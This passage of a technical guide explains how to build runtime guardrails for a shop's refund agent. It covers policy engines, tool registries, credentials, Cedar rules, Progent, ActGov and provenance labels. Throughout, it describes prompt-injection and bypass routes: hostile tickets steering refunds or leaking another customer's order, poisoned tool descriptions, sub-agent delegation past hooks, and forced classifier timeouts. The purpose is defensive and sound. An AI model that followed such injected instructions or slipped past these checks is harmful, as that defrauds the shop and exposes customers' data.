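| `post_model_call` | After the model responds, before the orchestrator acts |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs |
| `post_tool_call` | Before the tool's result goes back to the model |
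| `output` | Before the final answer leaves the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | At the end of the session |

Suppose the model requests a $400 refund for the kettle. At `pre_tool_call`, the orchestrator sends ACS a snapshot, which is a JSON record of everything a rule might need. ACS arranges it into a standard policy input. With invented values, and with the snapshot cut down to two entries, it could look like this:

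```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 400.00 }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "tool_call": {
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "args": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 400.00 }
    },
    "order": { "id": "1042", "price_paid": 40.00 }
  },
  "annotations": { "injection": { "score": 0.62 } },
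  "tool": { "name": "issue_refund", "clearance": "internal" }
}
```

The policy target is the part being checked, here the arguments. The annotations are evidence that ACS collects before it applies the rule. They can come from a classifier, a language model or an outside service. Here, a classifier has scored the ticket for signs of injection. The `tool` entry comes from the manifest, so it is written by the shop rather than the tool's supplier.

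ACS passes all this to a rule written in Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, or in Cedar, the language of AWS's gateway rules. The rule compares 400 with 40 and returns `deny`. The orchestrator then has to block the call, because ACS only makes the decision. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* states that the host "acts as the policy enforcement point".

An `allow` verdict lets the orchestrator proceed, and `warn` lets it proceed while recording a warning. `escalate` sends the call to a person or another approval system, and if none is available, the orchestrator must block it. The toolkit's version adds a fifth verdict, `transform`. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines this as replacing the target with a changed version, such as an answer with the card number removed.

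The interception point determines what a `deny` can prevent. At `post_tool_call`, it can keep a result from the model, but it can't stop a refund that the tool has already issued.

ACS keeps no state between calls that could affect later verdicts, so its rules depend on a complete and accurate snapshot. If the orchestrator leaves out the order, the rule has no price to compare. If the orchestrator takes the price from the model's own summary instead of the stored result of `look_up_order`, an attacker who misleads the model also controls the price the rule checks. Microsoft describes the runtime as deterministic but counts the annotations among its inputs, so a classifier whose score fluctuates can change the verdict on an identical call.

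The same manifest works with orchestrators written in Python, Node, .NET and Rust, so companies shouldn't have to rewrite each rule for each framework. But a rule that suits one business may not suit another. Microsoft's worked example forbids `send_email` to anyone outside the company, which would stop the shop's agent from answering customers. The specification is still a preview, and its details may change.

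### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard is another project with the same initials. It became public as version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, which Fogel (2026) wrote for Pillar, a security company that helped found the standard. Forkast reports that Zenity, another security company, originally developed the standard and that it came under OWASP in September.

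OWASP's standard defines messages between an agent and a separate program called the Guardian Agent, which is the decision point. A guardian needn't contain a model, and the one bar-capsule wrote for testing is a short deterministic program. Its possible answers are `allow`, `deny`, `modify`, `ask` and `defer`. Microsoft's runtime depends on a fresh snapshot each time, while OWASP's standard includes a running record of the session, in which a cryptographic hash links each entry to the one before.

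A draft of the Agent Control Standard lists 16 hooks. They include `memoryStore`, for when the agent saves a memory, `memoryContextRetrieval`, for when it reads stored memory back, and `subagentStart` and `subagentStop`, for when it hands part of a task to a second agent. Microsoft's eight interception points include no direct equivalents of these four. If the agent saves a memory through a tool, `pre_tool_call` covers it. If the orchestrator saves memories by itself, no interception point is specific to that write, and the stored text may not be inspected until `pre_model_call`, when it is mixed with everything else in the context.

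Hooks for sub-agents matter because an agent can bypass a guardrail by delegating. rocklambros found in review that the first adapter for Claude Code had no mapping for the start of a sub-agent, and that the test guardian allowed the tool that creates sub-agents. The main agent could therefore start a sub-agent without that step being evaluated. bar-capsule changed the guardian to restrict the tool by default.

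A product can conform to the draft without most of these hooks. The draft requires only the hooks for the start and end of a session, the incoming message or trigger, the tool request, the tool result and the agent's response. Products "should" implement the memory and sub-agent hooks when they can observe those events, so a company that buys a conforming product for its memory controls still has to check which hooks it has.

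### Deciding which tools the agent may have

Checking calls is too late for an attack called tool poisoning. The model reads the description of every available tool before it calls any, so a description with hidden instructions can misdirect the agent even if the agent never uses that tool. For example, a courier's tracking server could add an instruction to its tool description that each order record must be emailed to a certain address before a refund is issued. The model would then misuse the shop's own `send_email` tool.

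One defence is a registry, a list of the servers and tools that the company's agents may use. A reviewer examines each tool before adding it, and the orchestrator ignores everything else, including servers whose names differ from a trusted supplier's by one letter. Microsoft's toolkit also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and lookalike names. The scan can save the reviewer work, but like any detector, it can miss attacks.

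A supplier can also change a description after the company has approved it. To catch this, the shop can pin the definition by storing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text does:

```python
def admit(server, definition):
    key = (server, definition["name"])
    return key in approved and approved[key] == sha256_of(definition)
```

The orchestrator runs this check whenever it fetches the tool list, and does not show the model any tool that fails. The hash must cover the tool's name, description and schema. Even a supplier's spelling correction changes the hash, so the tool stays unavailable until someone approves the new text.

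Pinning doesn't cover the program behind the definition. The operator of `look_up_order` could leave the description unchanged and alter the server to copy each request to a third party. The shop can prevent this by running its own copy of the server from a fixed version of the code. If a supplier runs the server, the shop can only limit what the agent sends and which credentials the server holds.

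MCP's tool annotations can't establish which tools are safe. Four of them describe behaviour: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties. A tool without annotations counts as the worst case on all four, but the MCP project acknowledges that many servers omit them and that clients differ in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust, and the specification resolved the question by calling every annotation a hint.

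These hints still have some use if the orchestrator lets an unknown server's annotations add restrictions but never remove them. A false "destructive" label causes an unnecessary confirmation, but a deletion tool falsely labeled "read-only" can run without one. The shop should relax a check only on the basis of a label in its own registry or manifest.

### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changes for gateways

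Until this year, a client calling a remote MCP server first had to open a session, and every later request carried the session's identifier. A gateway that wanted to know which tool the agent was calling had to open the body of the message. The revision of 28 July 2026 removes the session and puts the tool's name in a header. The refund request now carries these two headers ahead of its JSON body:

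```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

According to the Model Context Protocol release post (2026), gateways can now route and authorise directly on these headers. The headers are enough to enforce a rule such as "this agent may not issue refunds". To enforce a price limit, a gateway also needs the amount, which is normally in the request body, although the revision allows custom headers to carry values from a tool's arguments.

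A gateway that reads only headers also depends on the server to check that they match the body. A script could put `read_ticket` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. Servers must reject such a mismatch, according to the post on the release candidate by Model Context Protocol (2026), and the final version has a dedicated error for it. But the server checks only after the gateway has let the request through. If the server skips the check, the refund runs under a permission to read tickets. A gateway in front of servers that the company doesn't control should compare the header and body itself.

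With sessions gone, a server issues a handle when it needs to connect one call to the next. The handle is an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, the shop could add a tool called `open_return` that creates a return and gives back the handle `R-58`, which the model includes in its call to `issue_refund`. A guardrail in a hook or gateway can then read the handle and require an approved return before any refund.

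An attacker can also target the handle, because the model writes that argument and a hostile ticket can influence what it writes. If the ticket mentions another customer's return, `R-57`, the model may pass that instead. The server therefore has to check that the return belongs to the customer the agent is serving, and can't treat knowing a handle as permission to use it.

A gateway whose rules depend on earlier calls can no longer group calls by session identifier, so it needs another way to tell which ones belong together. Each request should now include the client's name and version, but the client fills these in itself, so they don't prove who is calling.

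If a server needs an answer during a call, such as a confirmation, it now returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. The gateway should check the second request as if it were new, because details such as an amount may have changed. The release candidate's example spelled the marker `inputRequired`, while Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* gives `input_required` for the final version. A gateway built from the earlier example could fail to recognise the server's question.

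### When the check itself breaks

A decision point can crash, lose its network connection or return a response the orchestrator can't interpret. The enforcement point can then fail closed and block the call, or fail open and let it through.

Whether to fail open or closed seems to depend on which costs less. Suppose a bad refund costs the shop $400, and delaying a legitimate one costs $1 in staff time and goodwill. If one call in 1,000 is bad, letting a call through unchecked costs $0.40 on average and blocking it costs about $1, so failing open is cheaper. If one in 100 is bad, letting a call through costs $4 and blocking it costs $0.99, so failing closed is cheaper. The costs are equal at about one bad call in 400.

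This calculation is unreliable when an attacker can cause the failure. A customer might submit a ticket so long that the classifier times out, and then send the fraudulent request. The share of bad calls during that outage would be far higher than on an ordinary day, and the shop can't estimate it from past traffic. So `issue_refund` should fail closed even if everyday figures favour failing open, and a tool that can delete a database should certainly fail closed.

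The case for blocking `read_ticket` during an outage is weaker. An agent that can read a ticket but can't send or pay anything can do little harm, and the customer gets an answer sooner once the check recovers. `look_up_order` is less clear, because it puts private data in the context, and that data is still there when `send_email` starts working again.

Failing closed delays calls, and if a fault in the guardrail repeatedly shuts down customer support, someone will eventually be tempted to switch the guardrail off. Choosing separately for each tool whether the guardrail fails open or closed keeps the outage smaller.

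The two projects called ACS handle failures differently. Microsoft's runtime returns `deny` whenever it has an internal error. If the whole runtime is down, it can't return anything, so the orchestrator must block the call itself. According to bar-capsule, OWASP's standard lets the call proceed by default and writes an audit event, and a company has to choose blocking explicitly. The audit event lets staff discover the unchecked refund but doesn't recover the money.

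Choosing to block calls when the guardian fails may not cover every kind of failure. In the first adapters for Claude Code and Cursor, the setting applied only when the guardian was unreachable. If the guardian answered with a verdict the adapter didn't recognise, such as a misspelled `deny`, the adapter returned an empty reply, which both products treat as permission to continue. bar-capsule corrected this after the review.

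A slow answer also becomes a failure once the orchestrator's time limit expires. Fixed rules should rarely cause this. In Microsoft's internal microbenchmarks, evaluating typical rule sets took under a millisecond per call, in line with the 0.069 milliseconds in its overhead benchmark. A remote decision point adds a network round trip, and a language model among the annotators adds its own response time. The shop can avoid these delays for the price limit by checking it first, in the orchestrator, which can then refuse a $400 refund without waiting for a slow classifier.

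## Rules for a single call: identity, permission and arguments

A refund within the price limit can still go to the wrong person, because the limit checks the amount against the order but not who asked for the money. The shop therefore also needs rules about who or what requested a call and what that person or program may do.

### Whose authority a call uses

When the orchestrator forwards `look_up_order`, it attaches a credential that the order service uses to decide what it may return. The credential can belong to the customer, the agent, or a service account that several programs share.

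With the customer's credential, the agent can read only that customer's orders. If a ticket misleads the model into looking up another customer's order, the order service rejects the request. The agent can't use the same credential for `issue_refund`, because the shop doesn't let customers issue their own refunds. For that call, the agent needs its own account, ideally one that can only issue refunds. One agent may therefore reasonably use different credentials for different tools.

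A shared service account is the easiest to set up and usually the worst choice. If the support agent, the warehouse's stock program and the finance department's nightly report all use one account, it needs every permission that any of them needs. The logs record only the account's name, so they don't show which program made a call. If the agent misbehaves, the shop can't cut it off without also stopping the other two.

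In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that could write to a system directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

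An agent whose own account can read every order has the same problem as the compiler. Suppose a customer gives her neighbour's order number, 1077, as her own, and the agent replies with the neighbour's address. The order service accepts the request because the agent's credential is valid and order 1077 exists. Nothing checks whether the order belongs to the customer whose ticket the agent is handling.

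Having an agent act with the user's own credential limits the damage an attack can do but doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker in EchoLeak had no access of their own and used the employee's.

### Delegated credentials and sub-agents

A delegated credential identifies both the person and the program acting for them. It's usually a signed token, a short record whose signature lets the receiving service detect any alteration. For the kettle, the shop's login service could issue a token with these contents:

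```json
{
  "sub": "customer-88",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "order-service",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1791367800
}
```

Here `sub` is the customer and `act` is the party acting for her. The notation comes from a 2020 extension to OAuth, the standard that lets one program give another limited access. This token permits only reading, and only the order service should accept it. The token expires at 10:10 UTC on 7 October 2026, ten minutes after the login service issued it. The orchestrator attaches the token to the call, so the model never reads it and can't copy it into an email.

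Short expiry times help most with forgotten credentials. The stray token in the PocketOS case would have been useless if it had expired. Expiry does little to prevent misuse of a token that is still valid.

If the agent starts a sub-agent to trace a parcel, the sub-agent needs permission only to read one order. A sub-agent should receive no permission that its parent lacks. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds could start a sub-agent that is. The sub-agent's credential should also expire no later than the parent's.

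The shop can still run a separate payments agent with powers that the support agent lacks. But the payments agent then has to apply the refund rules itself, because it becomes another confused deputy if it treats a request from the support agent as permission.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) argues that identity standards such as OAuth establish who an agent is but not what it may do in a particular call. Uchibeke's company, APort, proposes a signed "passport" that lists the kinds of action an agent may take and their limits, for example $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. Software checks the passport on every call. The published algorithm compares the call's parameters with the limits and keeps no running total, so it can enforce the per-payment limit but cannot enforce the daily limit by itself.

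Uchibeke reports a test with a $5,000 bounty in which attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Because the policy changed between the two conditions, the result is better evidence for restrictive policies than for passports.

### How Cedar decides

Policy in AgentCore, the rule system for AWS's gateway, became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules use Cedar, and the gateway builds a Cedar request from the caller's token and the tool call. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes the parts:

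| Part of the request | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|
| Principal: who is calling | The `sub` field of the token, with the token's other claims attached as tags |
| Action: what the caller wants to do | The name of the tool |
| Resource: where it happens | The gateway itself |
| Context: the details | The arguments of the call |

A rule either permits or forbids requests that match its conditions. The two rules below adapt an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* to the shop, with shortened names. They assume that `issue_refund` also takes the order date.

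```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

The second condition adds 90 days to the order date and holds once that moment has passed. Three refunds then come out as follows:

| Refund | Does the `permit` match? | Does the `forbid` match? | Decision |
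|---|---|---|---|
| $120 on a 30-day-old order | Yes | No | Allow |
| $120 on a 120-day-old order | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| $700 on a 30-day-old order | No | No | Deny |

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` overrides every matching `permit`. The decision depends only on which rules match, not on their order. In many firewalls, by contrast, the first matching rule decides, so a correct rule in the wrong place can allow traffic that should be blocked.

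The two denials in the table have different causes, so a new rule may reverse only one of them. Suppose the shop later permits supervisors to issue refunds below $1,000. A supervisor's $700 refund now passes, since only the lack of a `permit` had stopped it, but the refund on the 120-day-old order still fails because a `forbid` blocks it. A `forbid` is useful even in a system that denies by default, because it still applies when a colleague writes an overly broad `permit`. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends it for emergency shutdowns and for restrictions that nobody should be able to override.

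If the shop forbids refunds after 90 days unless the customer has an extended warranty, the warranty only lifts that prohibition. As AWS points out, the refund still needs a matching `permit`, so a warranty holder can't get a $700 refund either.

Customers now write rules for the gateway in Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar rule, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. Dogwood adds conditions on detector scores and on earlier calls in the session. A rule that limits the total of several refunds would need to check those earlier calls. The software fills in the session history before Cedar makes its decision, InfoQ (2026) reports, so the same principles apply.

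### Facts from the token and arguments from the model

A rule on AWS's security blog permits a bulk discount if the customer has Platinum status and orders at least 50 items, none of them limited editions or seasonal specials. The status comes from the signed token, so the model can't invent it. The model writes the quantity and product types as arguments.

AWS says that the rules will reject unexpected arguments, but they can reject an argument only if it falls outside the permitted range, so a false argument inside the range passes. How much harm this does depends on how the tool uses the argument. The payment service pays whatever is in `amount`, so a model that writes 40 to satisfy a limit requests only $40. The `orderDate` argument, however, only describes the order. If the ticket gives last month as the purchase date for a kettle bought two years ago, the model may copy that date into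 the call, and the 90-day rule will then allow the refund.

The gateway's rules can't use the shop's records to correct the date. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the tool's arguments as the only context available to them, although rules can now also use the current time. A rule can cap refunds at $500, but it can't cap them at the price of the kettle unless that price is also passed as an argument. The page also lists no date type for arguments, so the blog's example may need changes before a gateway accepts it.

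It's safer to leave the date out of the tool's arguments. The model supplies only an order number, and ordinary code looks up the date, the price and the owner. The model can still write the wrong number, but if that order belongs to someone else, the code will catch the mistake by comparing the order's owner with the customer in the token.

The information in a token has limits too. The signature shows that the login service issued the information, but it may now be out of date. A customer who lost Platinum status an hour ago keeps the discount until her token expires. If the agent calls the gateway with its own account, the token identifies the agent, so rules about the token can't distinguish one customer from another. On gateways that use AWS's own account system instead of OAuth, rules can match the caller's identifier, but there are no tags for role or status.

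### What automated analysis of the rules finds

AWS analyzes Cedar rules with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Cedar leaves out loops and other features that would make rules hard to translate into formulas. Because the analysis covers all possible requests, it can find a bad case that nobody thought to test.

Some errors occur within a single rule. In one of AWS's examples, the author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule requires a customer's status to be both Gold and Platinum and never permits a refund. Another example permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, a condition that is always true.

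Other errors appear only when the solver checks the rules together. Suppose one rule permits refunds below $100 to Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 to Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule is plausible alone, but together they block every refund to a Gold customer. When someone attaches rules to the gateway, the analysis covers the whole set, and the operation fails if the analysis finds such an error.

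The solver can also compare two versions of a rule set. In AWS's example, the old rule gives no bulk discount on limited editions. The new one withholds the discount only if the product is a limited edition and the order exceeds 200 items. The new rule allows more discounts because the extra condition, which looks like a restriction, narrows the exception. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now qualifies for the discount. The analysis marks the discount rule as more permissive and the refund rule as unchanged.

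The analysis establishes what the rule means but not whether the company intended it, as with the refund cap that left out exactly $500. But if the analysis shows that one rule has become more permissive, someone who knows the business only has to decide whether that change was intended.

### Hiding forbidden tools from the model

The gateway can use the same rules before the model chooses a tool. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway has the caller's identity but no arguments yet. Cedar evaluates the rules as far as it can with that information, and the gateway leaves out every tool it would refuse regardless of the arguments. For example, the list would omit `issue_refund` for an agent working for a trainee who may not issue refunds, but include it for an agent with a $500 refund limit, because some refunds would be allowed.

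Hiding forbidden tools from a model doesn't always stop it from trying to call them, because a hostile ticket can supply a tool's name. AWS's claim that hiding tools eliminates a whole class of risk, since a model can't attempt to use a tool it doesn't know exists, is therefore too strong. The gateway still has to check each call, and it does. Hiding tools does reduce the number of attempts the model wastes on calls that would fail, and it keeps hidden instructions in a forbidden tool's description out of the model's context.

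### Permissive tools, self-enforcing tools and gates

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls a tool policy-permissive if it executes any well-formed call, even one that the business rules forbid. For example, an airline's cancellation tool might check that a booking exists and then cancel it, even though the fare rules don't allow cancellation. The tool returns no error, so the agent may report success. A self-enforcing tool checks the rules itself. A shop's cancellation tool, for instance, would confirm that an order is still pending before cancelling it, and return an error if it isn't.

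For permissive tools, Reddy and colleagues propose gates. A gate is a function that decides a call from the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A gate only reads data and never calls a model, so identical inputs always produce the same answer. The shop's refund gate could look like this:

```python
def refund_gate(tool, args, db):
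    if tool != "issue_refund":
        return "allow"
    order = db.get(args["order_id"])
    if order is None or order.age_days > 90:
        return "reject"
    remaining = order.price_paid - order.refunded
    if not 0 < args["amount"] <= remaining:
        return "reject"
    return "allow"
```

The age of the order now comes from the shop's database, so a false date in the ticket has no effect. The gate also subtracts earlier refunds, which prevents the agent from refunding the same kettle twice. It doesn't check who owns the order, because that would require the customer's identity from the token.

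A gate can make consistent decisions that are wrong. On an airline benchmark, four gates raised an agent's task completion rate, but one of them blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. The gates also failed open, meaning they let a call through when the gate itself hit an error, which would be the wrong setting for refunds.

Reddy and colleagues suggest putting the rule in the tool itself where possible, whereas AWS prefers a central set of rules because checks scattered across many services are hard to audit. Each approach suits different rules. No refund should exceed the price paid, whoever requests it, so that limit belongs in the tool, where it applies to every caller, including a script that bypasses the gateway. The tool can also check the order and record the refund in a single database transaction. With a separate gate, two simultaneous calls could both pass because neither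 refund had been recorded yet. Rules about which employees and agents may issue refunds are better kept in the central set, because they change more often and affect several tools.

Checking a single call isn't enough to enforce many company rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks the airline policy in τ²-bench into 43 requirements and finds that 29 can't be checked from a call's arguments alone, because they depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A gate with access to the database should be able to check some of those 29, but it can't confirm that the customer agreed to a fee.

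### Permissions for one task: Progent

Rules that apply to every ticket have to allow whatever any ticket might need. When a customer only asks where her parcel is, the agent still has permission to pay refunds. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would have only the permissions its current task needs, but nobody has time to write new rules for each ticket.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policies for tool calls. Suppose an employee tells the agent to find order 1042 and email the customer about it. Before the agent reads anything else, the model writes an initial policy from that request and the list of tools. The policy might permit `look_up_order` for order 1042 and `send_email` to any address. Code checks every call against the policy and blocks any that it doesn't permit. The agent receives an explanation of the refusal and can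 try something else.

The policy can change as the agent learns more. After each tool call, a model first decides whether an update might be necessary, without access to the tool's result, which could contain hostile text. If so, a model drafts a new policy with the result in its context. A solver then compares the two versions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

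A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and it takes effect at once. The order record contains the customer's address, for example, so the update might restrict `send_email` to that address. If P′ would allow even one call that P doesn't, the update is an expansion and needs approval. A line in the order record that persuades the model to add `issue_refund` would trigger this. Between approvals, then, the agent's permissions can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

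The guarantee is only as strong as the agent's existing policy. If that policy lets `send_email` send to any address, hostile text could induce the drafting model to restrict it to the attacker's address. The solver would accept this as a narrowing, because the earlier policy already allowed that address. The agent would then be unable to email the customer and might email the attacker instead.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that only tool results may be hostile. That distinction is less clear in customer support. If the employee says only "handle the next ticket", the customer's request arrives in a tool result, so adding `issue_refund` is an expansion caused by untrusted text, even if the kettle really is broken. A person could approve each expansion, or the shop could write a rule that automatically approves expansions for certain tools. Progent's conditions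 cover only a tool's name and arguments, so the price limit would still need a gate.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated office, banking and travel agents read emails, web pages and other data containing planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

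In these runs, software approved every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent the worst case, a user who agrees to everything. The solver's verdicts therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates came from the drafting model's choice of rules. Even an initial policy that never changed brought attack success on AgentDojo down to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was the most secure automatic setting, and human review of the initial policy and all expansions reduced the rate to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewers would have had few of them to check.

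### Rules prepared in advance: ActGov

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to draft rules, but finishes before deployment. The model works from tool descriptions, examples of normal tasks and records of successful attacks. A solver searches for situations where the rules would violate any of a fixed list of safety requirements. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators then review the result, and the rules stay fixed while the agent works.

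ActGov's task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources its task needs, and its invariants apply to every task. An invariant might block any outgoing message prompted by untrusted text. Other rules set conditions on doubtful calls, such as requiring approval when a payment's recipient is unclear.

The rules use a short list of facts about each call. Code determines some of them, such as whether the tool sends data outside the company. A language model determines others, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. The list limits the errors the model can make, but a wrong answer still leads to a wrong decision. The solver's proof covers the rules but not the facts the model supplies, so the mathematical guarantee that Zhang and colleagues claim applies to only part of the system.

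They compared several defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where tasks are longer and agents often have to take legitimate instructions from outside sources. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, the results included:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
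| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, rules prepared on the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

ActGov did far better than Progent on AgentDyn but completed fewer tasks on AgentDojo. The comparison favours ActGov because its rules came from half of each benchmark's attack cases, ten rounds of revision with GPT-5.5 and human review, while Progent drafts new rules for each task. A company should worry about the last row, where the tasks changed and ActGov stopped every attack but also most of the work. At the shop, a new returns process could have the same effect until someone prepared rules for it.

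The choice of drafting model mattered too. In AgentDyn runs without human review, the agent completed 53% of tasks with rules drafted by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only about 30% with rules from either of two other models. The attack success rate was 0.7% or less in all three cases, so a security test alone would hardly have shown which rules blocked most of the agent's work.

### When a model drafts the rules that bind it

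A language model can write the rules that restrict an agent, even when the agent runs on the same model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the model that served as the airline's agent also turned the airline's written policy into 16 rules against forbidden changes. These rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

The model drafted those rules from the airline's own document, and once they are in code, a customer can't change them by arguing with the model, so having a model draft them is less circular than it sounds. Progent's updates are riskier because the model drafts them while reading text that an attacker may control. Progent relies on the solver and the approver to protect against this.

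Misreading the policy is harder to guard against. A model that misunderstands the shop's refund policy when it drafts a rule may misunderstand it the same way when it acts as the agent. The rule would then pass the calls it was supposed to stop. AWS's advice on drafting Cedar rules in plain English includes examples of unclear wording. "Allow when A or B and C" has two readings, and code can't test whether an amount is "reasonable". AWS's software checks that a drafted rule refers to real tools and arguments, but a rule based on either reading of the first example would pass that check.

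People can correct draft rules, as they did for *LEANGUARD* (2026), which has 45 rules for simulated airline, retail and telecom agents. Two are still stricter than the policies they came from. Replaying old conversations can also reveal overly strict rules. *NOMOS* (2026) checks recorded runs in which an unguarded agent completed its task for calls that the new rules would have refused. The replay flagged a telecom rule that defeated its own purpose, although that rule was the reason for adding the replay. It flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules.

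Successful runs are less useful for finding rules that are too loose. To find those, the shop needs test calls it knows it must refuse, such as a $41 refund for the $40 kettle or a $40 refund for the neighbour's order. Someone who knows the refund policy should write these tests before reading the model's draft.

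## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done or read

A customer pays $450 for a coffee machine, order 1063, and opens a ticket asking for $400 back because the machine leaks. The agent issues the refund. A week later she opens another ticket about the same order, and the agent, in a new session, issues another $400. Each refund is below the price paid and below the shop's $500 cap, so a rule that checks one call at a time allows both, and the shop pays out $800 on a $450 sale.

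Emails raise a similar problem. Suppose the shop adds a `read_file` tool for internal documents, and the agent opens the fraud guide, which lists the refund patterns that staff investigate. A reply to a customer would have been harmless before the agent read the guide, but now it could quote it, even though the tool and the recipient are the same. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is fine for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

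A rule to stop the double refund must check how much the shop has already paid on the order, which a counter can record. Stopping the leak depends on tracking what the agent has read, so developers attach provenance labels to data.

### Counters and budgets

A gate that subtracts earlier refunds from the price paid already contains a simple counter. It allows a new refund only if

r + a ≤ p,

where r is the amount already refunded on the order, a is the new refund and p is the price paid. The second request for the coffee machine fails because 400 + 400 is more than 450. The gate has to take r from the order record, because the second ticket started a new conversation. To keep two simultaneous requests from both passing, the function below checks and updates the record in one transaction:

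```python
def reserve_refund(db, order_id, amount):
    with db.transaction():
        order = db.get_and_lock(order_id)
        if amount <= 0 or order.refunded + amount > order.price_paid:
            return "deny"
        order.refunded += amount
        db.save(order)
        return "allow"
```

The lock makes a second request wait until the first has finished. The function reserves the money before the payment service sends it, so if the payment fails, the shop's code has to subtract the reserved amount. If the payment service's reply gets lost, the customer may or may not have the money, so the code should keep the reservation and repeat the request under the same identifier, which lets the payment service recognise a duplicate.

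A budget limits the total over many calls, usually within a period. The shop has to decide whose calls to add together. With a budget of $500 per session, an attacker who opens 20 tickets gets 20 budgets, or $10,000. A budget of $5,000 a day for the whole agent caps the loss however many tickets arrive. But an attacker who uses it up by nine in the morning blocks every honest refund for the rest of the day, so the shop may prefer to send refunds above the budget to an employee instead of blocking them. It should also count over the last 24 hours rather than from midnight, because a budget that resets at midnight lets someone take $5,000 just before the reset and another $5,000 just after.

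Budgets can also limit how much data an agent reads. If a typical ticket needs one or two order lookups, a limit of ten per ticket will stop an agent from copying the customer database, whatever made it try. But a budget does little to protect the fraud guide, since one email is enough to leak it.

### How provenance labels combine

A provenance label records how much the orchestrator trusts a piece of data and who may read it. Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics for computer systems in 1976, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents.

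Write a label as (t, R), where t is either trusted or untrusted and R is the set of permitted readers. When a program or a model derives new data from two inputs, the result gets the label

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂),

where untrusted counts as lower than trusted. In words, the result is trusted only if both inputs are, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. For example, if staff and the courier may read one document, and staff and the customer may read another, only staff may read a summary of the two.

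A call is then allowed only if the data behind the decision to make it is trusted and every recipient belongs to R for the data the call sends.

The orchestrator can follow these rules exactly when ordinary code copies a value, but not inside a language model, because the model processes its whole context together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, lists separating the information flows inside a model as an unsolved research problem. The safe assumption is that anything in the context may have influenced the model's output, so the output gets the combined label of the entire context.

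For example, in ticket 311, customer 88 reports the broken kettle. Below her complaint is an instruction for support to email the record for her neighbour's order, 1077, to an outside address, and the model follows it.

| What enters the context | Its label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's request to deal with ticket 311 | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
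| The ticket | Untrusted; customer 88 and staff | Untrusted; customer 88 and staff |
| The record for order 1077 | Trusted; the neighbour and staff | Untrusted; staff only |

The model now requests `send_email` to the outside address. The call fails the trust test because the context contains the ticket, and it fails the confidentiality test because the outside address isn't on the list of permitted readers. The orchestrator didn't have to recognise the hostile line as an attack, so rewording it wouldn't have helped the attacker.

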